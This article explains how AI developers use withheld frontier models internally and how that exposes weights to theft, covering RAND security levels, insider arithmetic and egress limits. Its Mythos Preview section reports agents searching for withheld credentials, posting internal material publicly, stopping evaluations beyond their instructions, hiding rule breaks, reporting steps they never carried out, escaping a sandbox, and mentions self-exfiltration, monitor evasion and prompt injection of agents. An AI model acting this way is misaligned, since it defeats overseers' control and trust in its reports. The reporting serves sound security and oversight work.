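# Internal research use of frontier AI models withheld from public release

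## What it means to withhold a model and keep using it

A company that withholds a trained AI model from the public usually keeps using it internally. Staff study the model, test it for dangerous abilities and use it in their work, increasingly on the code and experiments that go into the next model. Laws and research papers usually call this internal deployment. It affects security because a trained model is a set of files that someone could steal, and each person, machine or copy that the work requires can give a thief another way to reach those files.

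The files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI announced in 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights. At four bytes each, they take up roughly six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run GPT-2 without OpenAI's help. Today's leading models are far larger, but whoever has the weights can still run the model without its developer.

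Most people who use a model have only query access, which is permission to send the model inputs and read its outputs. A subscriber who types a question into Google's Gemini app has query access, and so does a Google engineer who asks the same model to fix a bug. Weight access is permission to read, copy or change the model's weights, or to administer a system that holds them in usable form. A researcher who retrains a copy of a model to see how its behaviour changes has weight access, as does an administrator of the servers the model runs on, even if they have never queried it.

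Employees often have much wider query access than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes outside access as metered, logged and confined to fixed interfaces. Inside the company, some staff can rewrite the instructions a model receives before each request, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools. This access lets them change what the model does, but it doesn't let them copy the weights.

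A withheld model is a trained model that its developer has not made generally available, even if staff or selected partners use it. The full GPT-2 was withheld for most of 2019, while OpenAI and several universities ran experiments on it. Internal use means any use of a model by its developer, whether for study, testing or work. Kwon and Casper use "internal deployment" a little more narrowly, for systems that already perform tasks inside the company, not those still under development.

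An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools. To speed up a slow piece of software, for example, an agent can read the code, rewrite part of it, run the tests and try again when they fail. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal agent may have permission to read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, which an outside chatbot would not. Any count of who has access at a company therefore has to include its agents.

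A helpful-only version is a version of a model without its trained refusals. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 essay by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, gives the example of an image generator that produces whatever picture the user requests. Such versions are useful for measuring what a model can do, because if a model declines to write an attack program, the tester still does not know whether it could have written one. According to Kwon and Casper, companies also use helpful-only versions for research and development more generally, where an unrestricted model is more useful to them.

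### Study, evaluation and work

Researchers study how a model behaves, what happens inside it and whether it pursues the goals its developer intended. The access they need depends on the question. They can learn a good deal about behaviour from queries alone, for example by running one scenario a thousand times with small changes and counting the results. To study the model's internals, they read the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which requires running it on a system that holds the weights. Alignment research tries to give models the intended goals and limits, and often involves retraining, which changes the weights.

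Evaluation for dangerous abilities is narrower and tests whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, or could cause serious harm acting on its own. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to attack the model. It then used their findings to train the model to better refuse requests such as those for help making dangerous chemicals.

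METR argues that developers should run these tests before widespread internal use, because a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. The harm could come through theft, misuse by employees, or agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. Tests run just before release would come too late to prevent it, whereas a carmaker can leave crash tests until just before sale because an unsold car endangers hardly anyone.

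Using the model for the company's own work usually involves the most people. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4, its staff were using the model for customer support, sales, content moderation and programming. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's internal code and that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper cite both remarks. They also cite OpenAI's Sam Altman, who set targets of an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

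A model can help build another by writing training code, analysing experiments, or grading the answers from which the other model learns. OpenAI was already doing some of this in 2023. During GPT-4's safety training, a classifier built from GPT-4 scored the model's answers to sensitive requests, and OpenAI used those scores in the training. OpenAI also had GPT-4 help people judge the outputs of AI systems, and described this as the start of the second phase of its alignment strategy. That was both research and routine work, so a company that wanted to allow study but forbid productive use would have trouble separating the two.

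### From sealed storage to release

A developer that wanted to use a model as little as possible would store the weights and never run them. METR points out that ending internal use ends the harms that come from that use, just as closing a public service stops outsiders from abusing it, but the weights could still be stolen. The security they need depends on who might try to steal them, and the research institute RAND defines five levels of protection for weights, ranked by the attacker each should stop.

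A developer can let a small team run the withheld model, perhaps the people who evaluate it and a few researchers. It can also open the model to all staff, and engineers then tend to build it into the tools they use every day. Selected partners can get access too, either by sending queries to the developer's servers or by receiving the weights, which puts a copy of the model on machines the developer does not control.

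Releasing a model can mean publishing its weights or only letting people use it through a service. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, after which nobody had any reason to steal them. It released GPT-4 only through ChatGPT and a programming interface for developers, so the weights were still worth stealing after the public could use the model. A model can also be partly released and partly withheld, as when a company keeps an unrestricted version for its staff and offers customers a more guarded one.

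### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, withholding the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company was concerned people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

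OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, putting out larger versions and watching for harm after each. The first version had 124 million weights, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company had expected replications, writing in February that some researchers could reproduce its results and that withholding the model would mainly allow time for discussion.

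The full model came out in November, nine months after the announcement. Readers in a survey rated its text's credibility at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version, and OpenAI took the small difference as an argument for releasing it. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. In its published reasoning, it said little about theft. It was concerned about what people would do with a released model, and saw withholding as useful only until other groups built their own.

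OpenAI withheld GPT-4 out of public view. It announced the model on 14 March 2023 (quoted in Willison 2023) and began giving paying subscribers access straight away. By then it had spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour using lessons from adversarial testing. In the accompanying technical paper, quoted on the reference page *GPT 4*, OpenAI reported spending eight months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes, which puts the start at about August 2022. The outside testers knew about the model during those months. Unlike with GPT-2, the public had no chance to debate the decision to withhold the model while it was in force.

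### Gemini 4 Argon

By 2026 the largest developers were openly withholding models while using them heavily. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release that year, and Google did the same for a shorter time with Gemini 4 Argon. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that when Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, the only outsiders who could use it were members of its Fairwind Program. Flynn (2026) had introduced Fairwind at the start of September, in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, as a limited-access programme for governments and trusted partners.

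Google said that Argon could find, confirm and patch critical software vulnerabilities without human help. An attacker would value the same skill, so it is understandable that defenders got access first. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that the company described a phased approach as necessary for safety and was still adjusting the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release.

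Many people could still use Argon despite the restriction. More than 650 organisations had joined Fairwind by the end of September, including the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Riley reported that thousands of Google employees were already using the model. Google's internal teams had a version without the cyber guardrails, and Google also gave this version to Fairwind members for defensive work. It is close to a helpful-only version, though only for cyber.

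Google's engineers were giving Argon's agents large jobs. One was to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. This included the more than 800,000 lines at the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system, and those rewrites were still being audited and tested. Another job was to find wasted memory in Google's data centres, where the agents' changes freed more than 300 tebibytes.

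On 13 October, thirteen days after the announcement, Google released the model to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers, as its chief AI architect reported in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) relays Google's figures on its own engineers' work with the model in Antigravity, the company's coding tool. With Argon, submissions of agent-written code rose by more than 35 per cent, and the share of changes that engineers had to undo fell by nearly a third. Counts of submissions are a rough measure of useful work, but these figures suggest why a company would be reluctant to keep a finished model from its engineers, even for a few weeks.

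Outsiders know about Argon's two weeks because Google chose to announce the model before releasing it. There is no such record for models that a company never mentions, and Kwon and Casper note that neither governments nor the public can reliably tell which systems a developer is running internally. Any estimate of how common the practice is depends on what companies disclose.

The early example of GPT-2 suggests that some studies need much more access to a model than others. In 2019 OpenAI shared the unreleased full model with four research organisations. Researchers at Cornell University needed only GPT-2's text to test whether people believed its writing. In one group, 72 per cent judged its news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 models to write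 propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Retraining changes a model's weights, so the centre presumably worked on its own copy. OpenAI drew on both studies when it decided to release the model.

An extra copy of GPT-2 posed little danger once several other groups had already replicated it. An extra copy is more dangerous when the model can find critical flaws in the world's software and few others could build it. The open questions are how much access useful research on such a model needs, and how much that access adds to the risk of theft.

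## How internal use exposes a model to theft

Someone can steal a model even if nobody is using it, and this was part of METR's January 2025 argument for earlier testing. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys their work. METR wants the same for AI that could automate AI research or help build biological weapons, and wants companies to secure their model weights before developing more powerful models.

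METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, presumably because thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of. But as METR argues, the risk begins as soon as there are trained weights worth stealing. How large the risk is, and how much internal use adds to it, depends on who wants the weights and how many ways there are to reach them.

People worry most about theft by states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues that unreleased models would be more useful to China than anything on the market, particularly those that companies build for AI research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese spies steal a model that its developer uses internally but has not released. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence of how likely such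 a theft is. But real leaks have happened. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a developer has permanently lost control of a model that ranked among the best of its day at least once, and arguably twice. RAND cites models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

### From storage to daily use

Suppose a company has just trained a model with a trillion weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. The company encrypts the file, stores one copy and doesn't run the model. A thief who copies the file can't use it without the key, so the people who could most easily steal the model are those who administer the storage and the system that holds the keys. There might be a dozen of them, and a backup at another site would add a few more.

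To run the model, the company has to decrypt its weights and load them onto inference servers, the machines that compute the model's answers. The decrypted weights stay in the servers' memory while the model runs. During that time, the servers' administrators can access the weights, and so can anyone who finds a flaw in the servers' software.

Confidential computing would reduce this risk. The chip decrypts the data only inside a sealed part of its hardware, which is meant to stop even the machine's administrator from reading it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, but in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for production use, and the versions available for AI chips did not protect against physical attacks.

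Once several hundred engineers are using the model, the company needs many running copies and may not have enough chips in one building. A second data centre holds another copy of the weights and has its own guards, technicians and network engineers. If the company rents the data centre, it also has to trust the cloud provider's staff. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models with only one outside company, its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even under that policy, the security of unreleased models depended on both companies.

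Researchers then make altered copies. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists the kinds that a company may hold, including helpful-only versions and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave, for example by cheating on tests, to study the behaviour. A company may also train a version on biological data to see how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Each fully retrained copy takes up another two terabytes. Some retraining methods save only a small file of changes, but running the result still requires the original weights.

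These copies can be more dangerous to lose than the original. A thief who takes a helpful-only version doesn't have to remove the refusals, and one who takes the version trained on biological data also gets the extra training. The copies may also get less attention. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that a company may never evaluate a variant made for a small research project, so nobody decides whether it needs stronger protection. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate way to steal a model, and notes that researchers may copy weights to another server just to use them.

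Contractors may then get access to test the model or to write and grade training examples. They often use their own computers and work for an employer with its own security practices. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model this way does not give someone its weights, but the incident shows how a company can lose track of who is using its systems.

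Finally, staff use agents, and an agent that fixes code needs credentials, such as a password or digital key, for the systems that store and test the code. If the agent is speeding up the inference servers, its credentials may give access to systems close to the weights. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or software package that the agent will read, and RAND's list of attacks includes inputs that cause a model to run an attacker's code. METR also raises the possibility that an agent pursuing its own aims would copy its weights out of the company. One engineer may run many agents at once, so a company that counts only its employees will underestimate how many users its systems have.

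### RAND's attacks and security levels

RAND based its report on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them in the real world. Four of the groups cover ordinary hacking:

- running malicious code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing credentials
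- breaking the system that checks credentials
- going round that system, perhaps through a forgotten copy

Attacks that could steal a model fall into five groups. Four of them cover eavesdropping and attacks on isolated networks, physical entry, compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. These four range from a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer to a military takeover of the building. The fifth group is specific to AI and includes attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not protect against the others, so a company that encrypts its weights perfectly can still lose them through a bribed administrator.

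RAND based each security level on a grade of attacker. It first defined five grades, then worked out with its experts what a company would need to stop attackers of each grade. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encrypted weights; a log of who opened them |
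| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; a check for stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware; four independent layers |
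| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. RAND's scale first covers insiders at SL3, although RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks to a company at SL2.

Much of RAND's advice for SL3 would undo steps just described for the two-terabyte model. RAND says the company should keep the weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't copy them without approval. Several people, including a senior executive, should approve any new copy, such as one for a new data centre.

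It should also cut the number of people with access. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 could work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 could run their own code on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out.

The third piece of advice is to harden the interfaces, the software through which people and programs reach the weights. Most staff only need to send and receive text. Researchers who retrain the model need more, but they can send examples in and corrections back through a few approved functions without reading the weights. The security team has to check these functions carefully, because even one that returns a single weight by its position in the file could let a user rebuild the model by calling it a trillion times. For work that no approved function allows, RAND suggests the isolated network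 or the limited connection.

Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces ease this conflict, because people who can use the model but can't copy its weights add much less risk. That seems right for engineers who use the model to write code. Interfaces help less with research on a model's internals, because much of the popular software for that work requires full access to the weights.

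### Where the companies stand

In December 2026 the leading companies were still struggling to meet SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter.

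RAND didn't intend its benchmarks as a formal standard that a company passes or fails. A single level is also an incomplete summary, since a company can have some SL4 measures while lacking some from SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written earlier in the year, rated the leading companies slightly higher, broadly at SL3. By either assessment, they could not count on keeping out a determined state, and Rosen's remark suggests that their protection against insiders was also incomplete.

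Even a small team can get into a leading AI company. In 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*). An intruder who gets in may still be a long way from the weights. Companies have been recruiting people who know how intelligence services work, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, 2026). This hiring fits RAND's advice that companies have staff with hands-on experience of state-backed attackers from SL3 upwards.

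In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible. By August 2026 it had changed its view for inference data centers. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology, using devices that let data travel in only one direction. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May.

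RAND's design has fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. It would also suit a company running a finished model for a few users, but it would make work much harder for researchers who change the model and its software every day.

### How the number of insiders matters

A rough calculation shows why RAND wants so few people to have weight access. Let *p* be the chance that one person steals the weights, or helps a thief, in a given year. The chance that this person does not is 1 − *p*. If *n* people have access and each acts independently, the chance that none of them does it is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance *P* of at least one theft or attempt to help a thief is therefore:

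P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The true value of *p* is unknown. If it were 0.1 per cent, or one person in a thousand each year, a figure chosen only for illustration, *P* would be about 2 per cent with 20 people, 9.5 per cent with 100 and about 86 per cent with 2,000. If *p* were 0.01 per cent, *P* would still be about 18 per cent with 2,000 people, compared with 0.2 per cent with 20.

The formula assumes that each person's decision is independent of the others', which is doubtful. Staff at one company go through the same screening and may share the same grievances, and a foreign intelligence service may approach several of them. Suppose that *p* is 0.01 per cent in a quiet year and 0.19 per cent in a year when such a service is recruiting, and that the two kinds of year are equally likely. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the figure for 2,000 people falls from 86 per cent to about 58 per cent.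 The figure for 20 people hardly changes.

That lower figure is less reassuring than it seems, because when insiders have a common cause, two or three are more likely to appear in the same year. Together they could defeat a rule that requires two people to approve any copy of the weights.

A larger staff also gives a recruiter more people to choose from, and some are easier to recruit than others. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can pose as campaigners for a cause the employee already believes in, such as slowing down AI or making the company more open. Cuba recruited Ana Montes, who spied for it inside American intelligence for well over a decade, because she opposed US policy in Central America. However, an intelligence service has only so many recruiters, so doubling the company's staff probably doesn't double the number of approaches.

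Colleagues can also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data out of their organisations. In almost 40 per cent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This is a reason to make concerns easy to report, and perhaps to keep teams small enough that people know each other.

The value of *p* also depends heavily on the kind of access. An administrator of the weight servers may be able to start a copy with a few commands. An employee with only query access would have to break into those servers much like an outsider, but with the advantage of a company account. They could instead try to work out the weights from the model's answers, or train an imitation on those answers, though an imitation is a different model. RAND's experts were very unsure how well either attack would work.

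If query access makes *p* a hundred times lower, at 0.001 per cent, then 2,000 people with query access add about as much risk as 20 with weight access. The risk from the two groups together is about 4 per cent a year. The 86 per cent figure would apply only to a company that let all 2,000 reach the weights. Thousands of Google employees were using Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026, but most presumably could not copy it.

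Staff with query access can still help a thief without meaning to. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began when attackers exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. RAND attributes a large share of insider risk to mistakes and poor security habits. Even loyal staff therefore add to the total risk, and the formula omits their contribution if *p* covers only deliberate theft.

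### How fast the weights can leave

A thief who can read the weights still has to get them out. Transferring two terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, which gives a security team very little time to notice. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes about 23 days.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time, so larger models take longer to steal. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would have done little to protect GPT-2, whose six gigabytes could leave in under two hours. RAND warns that egress limits may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

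The cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the amount users legitimately need to take out. Suppose each user draws 4 megabytes of text a day. That is roughly 700,000 words, far more than anyone could read, but someone running several agents might use it. Fifty users then need 200 megabytes a day, and a thief who used that entire allowance would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years, to remove two terabytes. With 5,000 users, the company has to allow 20 gigabytes a day, and the thief could remove the same amount in 100 days.

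RAND suggests a limit for SL4 that is of the same order of magnitude as the smaller allowance. The data leaving in a year, over all connections together, should not exceed about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, though RAND adds that the right threshold needs more research. For the two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 274 megabytes a day, which is enough for 68 of these users. Serving all 5,000 would exceed the limit more than seventyfold unless the company cut the amount of text each user took out.

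These times are also too long, because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. The hypothetical model uses 16 bits for each weight, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would leave 500 gigabytes to send, which would take 25 days with 5,000 users or just under seven years with 50. Part of a model may also be useful. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their actual size. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take ten days with 5,000 users or a little under three years with 50.

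But a thief who took the whole allowance would leave nothing for other users, who would soon complain. A thief who took only a tenth of it to avoid detection would need ten times as long. During that time the security team might notice the unusual traffic, and the model would lose some of its value as newer ones appeared.

RAND suggests that researchers allowed to run their own code on the weights might each receive a quota of one gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher acting alone would need 2,000 months, or about 167 years, to take out the full two terabytes. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 40 months, or ten months for the 4-bit version. The limit on the number of accounts therefore matters as much as the quota.

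RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and likely to obstruct legitimate work. Much depends on where the limit is enforced, because an intruder who takes over the network may be able to switch off a limit set in software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the limit built into the hardware, for example by using cables that can't carry more data than the limit allows. Anthropic's egress controls worked at the network level, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Egress limits don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so RAND also asks for guards and searches.

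Work that stays inside the protected network needs no egress allowance. An agent can read a million lines of code, rewrite them and run the tests without sending anything out, if the code and test machines are also inside. A model can also write terabytes of training examples for its successor, if the successor trains on the same network. So if a company uses a withheld model mainly to build the next one, its heaviest uses may add little to the traffic counted against the egress cap.

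People are harder to place inside the protected area. When that area is a data centre, RAND counts the company's own offices as outside it, so an engineer who reads an agent's code at their desk uses up some of the egress allowance. A short summary uses less of it than a full log, but gives the engineer less chance to spot a mistake. If the company moves its code, test machines and training runs inside to reduce egress, it has to protect more software and credentials on the same network as the weights.

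## Anthropic's internal use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April and offered it only to selected partners, for cyber defence. By then, Anthropic was using the model for a good deal of its own work. Alongside the announcement, it published long accounts of that work, what had gone wrong during it, and how the company protects the model's weights.

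### The 24-hour review

Anthropic used to give its staff access to a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. The company put early versions directly into tools such as Claude Code, where agents can work without asking for approval at each step.

Early signs from training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that such a model could damage the company's own systems if it behaved badly inside them. So, for the first time, Anthropic held a new model back from agent work for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

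Alignment, security and interpretability staff (the last group studies what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. They gave the model a week of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents and watched what it did. They checked whether it would deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, and whether it could finish a hidden task without a monitor detecting it. In one variant they suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, in case it behaved well only because it recognised one. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights.

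Mythos Preview refused, even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about malicious instructions in its setup. The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals. However, it was better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at completing hidden tasks unnoticed, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

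### Six weeks of use

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), staff used Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and product safeguards. It wrote code and generated data, often as an autonomous agent and sometimes with little human attention. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though it was not fully reliable. Its agents could use the company's computing resources but had no permission to manage who could access which systems.

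No critical part of Anthropic's research relied on Mythos Preview's work without human review. The company did not think the model was dramatically speeding up AI research yet.

Anthropic also had several versions of the model, each with its own weights to protect. It saved snapshots during training, and staff worked with earlier ones before the final one was ready. For some of its tests on biological weapons, the company used a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. Outside testers, including government organisations, had access too.

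### What the review missed

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In many of them, an agent got round something blocking its task in a way that nobody had authorised. Some agents searched for credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases obtained them. One agent posted internal technical material on a public website against its user's wishes. Another was asked to stop a single evaluation and stopped every similar evaluation running at the company. In rare cases an agent seemed to know that it had broken a rule and tried to hide it.

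In a related incident during a test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and contact the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. The sandbox was separate from the system that held the model's weights, and the model did not show that it could reach them.

Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions, and the company adjusted its training several times in response. Anthropic considers the final version its best-aligned model so far, but thinks it probably also poses the greatest alignment risk of any of its models. It compares the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but put clients in more danger because people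 hire experts for harder climbs.

*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urges policymakers to treat the model as a warning about loss of control as well as misuse. The incidents inside Anthropic support this view because they involved no malicious user.

The 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behaviour. Much of it arose in long sessions in which an agent works on a networked computer, and such sessions are hard to imitate in automated tests. The testing group was too small to try as many kinds of task as the whole company would. Testers also had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

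Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a short review anyway. Suppose a model tries to hide that it broke a rule once in every 100,000 interactions, which is about the upper limit Anthropic gives for early versions. The formula for insiders also applies here, with *p* as the chance of the behaviour in one interaction and *n* as the number of interactions. Testers who examine 10,000 interactions have a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. To have a 95 per cent chance, they need about 300,000. A small group could hardly produce that many varied interactions in a day, but several hundred engineers running agents probably could in a few weeks.

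Anthropic learned of the behaviour through reports from staff and from automatic monitors, in which Opus 4.6 read the agents' work afterwards and flagged anything suspicious. Filters reduced the number of flags, and researchers read about 50 cases a week. The monitors covered most staff use of agents, but not training or most evaluations.

A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the monitors and found an approach that one of them almost never caught, although Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover such weaknesses by itself. In two incidents, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both, but the filters did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic's count of a few dozen incidents is therefore probably incomplete.

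Internal use also drew Anthropic's attention to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, its check of training tasks had let through some that encouraged bad behaviour, and some sandboxes had faults that a model as skilled as Mythos Preview could exploit. Late in its evaluation, Anthropic also realised it had risked underestimating the model's abilities and trusting the model's written reasoning too much. It did not consider these errors a significant danger with this model, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

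### Why Anthropic withheld the model

In tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In defensive work, Anthropic used it to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic withheld the model from release mainly because attackers could use the same ability.

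Anthropic withheld the model from public release and offered it to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's terms limit these organisations to using the model for cybersecurity work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, four other large companies and about 40 more organisations as partners.

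Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The third version of the policy took effect on 24 February, the day internal use began. Under this version, the company publishes regular Risk Reports, the first of which covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. When it releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the risks. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

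The company could therefore have changed its mind without breaking its own rules. In June it released Fable, a version of Mythos with additional safeguards, according to a news report that US Rep. Liccardo's office republished.

Withholding the model kept its hacking ability from the general public but did not reduce internal use, which was still heavy on the day of the announcement. The security of the weights therefore depended on Anthropic's other protections.

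### How Anthropic protects the weights

The protections are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic first activated in May 2025 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. For example, they are meant to stop a criminal group from stealing the model's weights by starting with an engineer's laptop.

The group sends a malicious attachment. Anthropic's laptops run only approved software, so the attachment should not start. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) claims only that this stops less sophisticated malware. The group then tries to steal a password with a fake login page. Staff log in with hardware security keys, small devices that work only with the genuine site, so a stolen password is not enough to get in.

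The group could instead steal the digital pass that a computer keeps after someone logs in. However, systems that hold the weights accept only approved devices managed by Anthropic, and they reject sensitive requests from outside approved networks. Privileged users must also log in again every hour, so a stolen pass soon stops working.

The group might break into a less important system and try to reach others from there, but network separation should stop it from reaching the systems that hold the weights. Even inside the right network, one employee's account isn't enough to access the weights. The employee has to use a physical key and give a reason, and a second employee has to approve the request, so the group would have to deceive or recruit two people. Approved access lasts only for a limited time.

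If it managed that, another control would prevent it from writing the weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's perimeter. It would have to send them over the network, where egress limits would slow the transfer and give the security team time to notice. In 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

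An agent doing internal work starts with much more access than the criminal group. It already runs on approved machines inside the company's network, with credentials staff have given it, so defences against malware and fake login pages hardly affect it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive internal access, and that this increases the risk of exposing data.

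Anthropic also considered whether the model might copy its own weights to an outside server. It saw its weight security as only weak reassurance against this, and relied more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to escape and the limited harm it could do if it escaped. Anthropic noted that such a copy would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from, probably with weaker security.

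### The attackers Anthropic left out

ASL-3 should stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies. Anthropic excluded states that target it specifically from the standard, and in 2025 it also excluded about ten other groups with comparable resources. The last exclusion, "sophisticated insiders", covers more people than the name suggests.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition doesn't depend on skill. An engineer who may request an hour on a server that runs the model is a sophisticated insider, and therefore out of scope, even with no hacking experience. A skilled hacker in the sales department who has no way to get such access is a "basic" insider and within scope.

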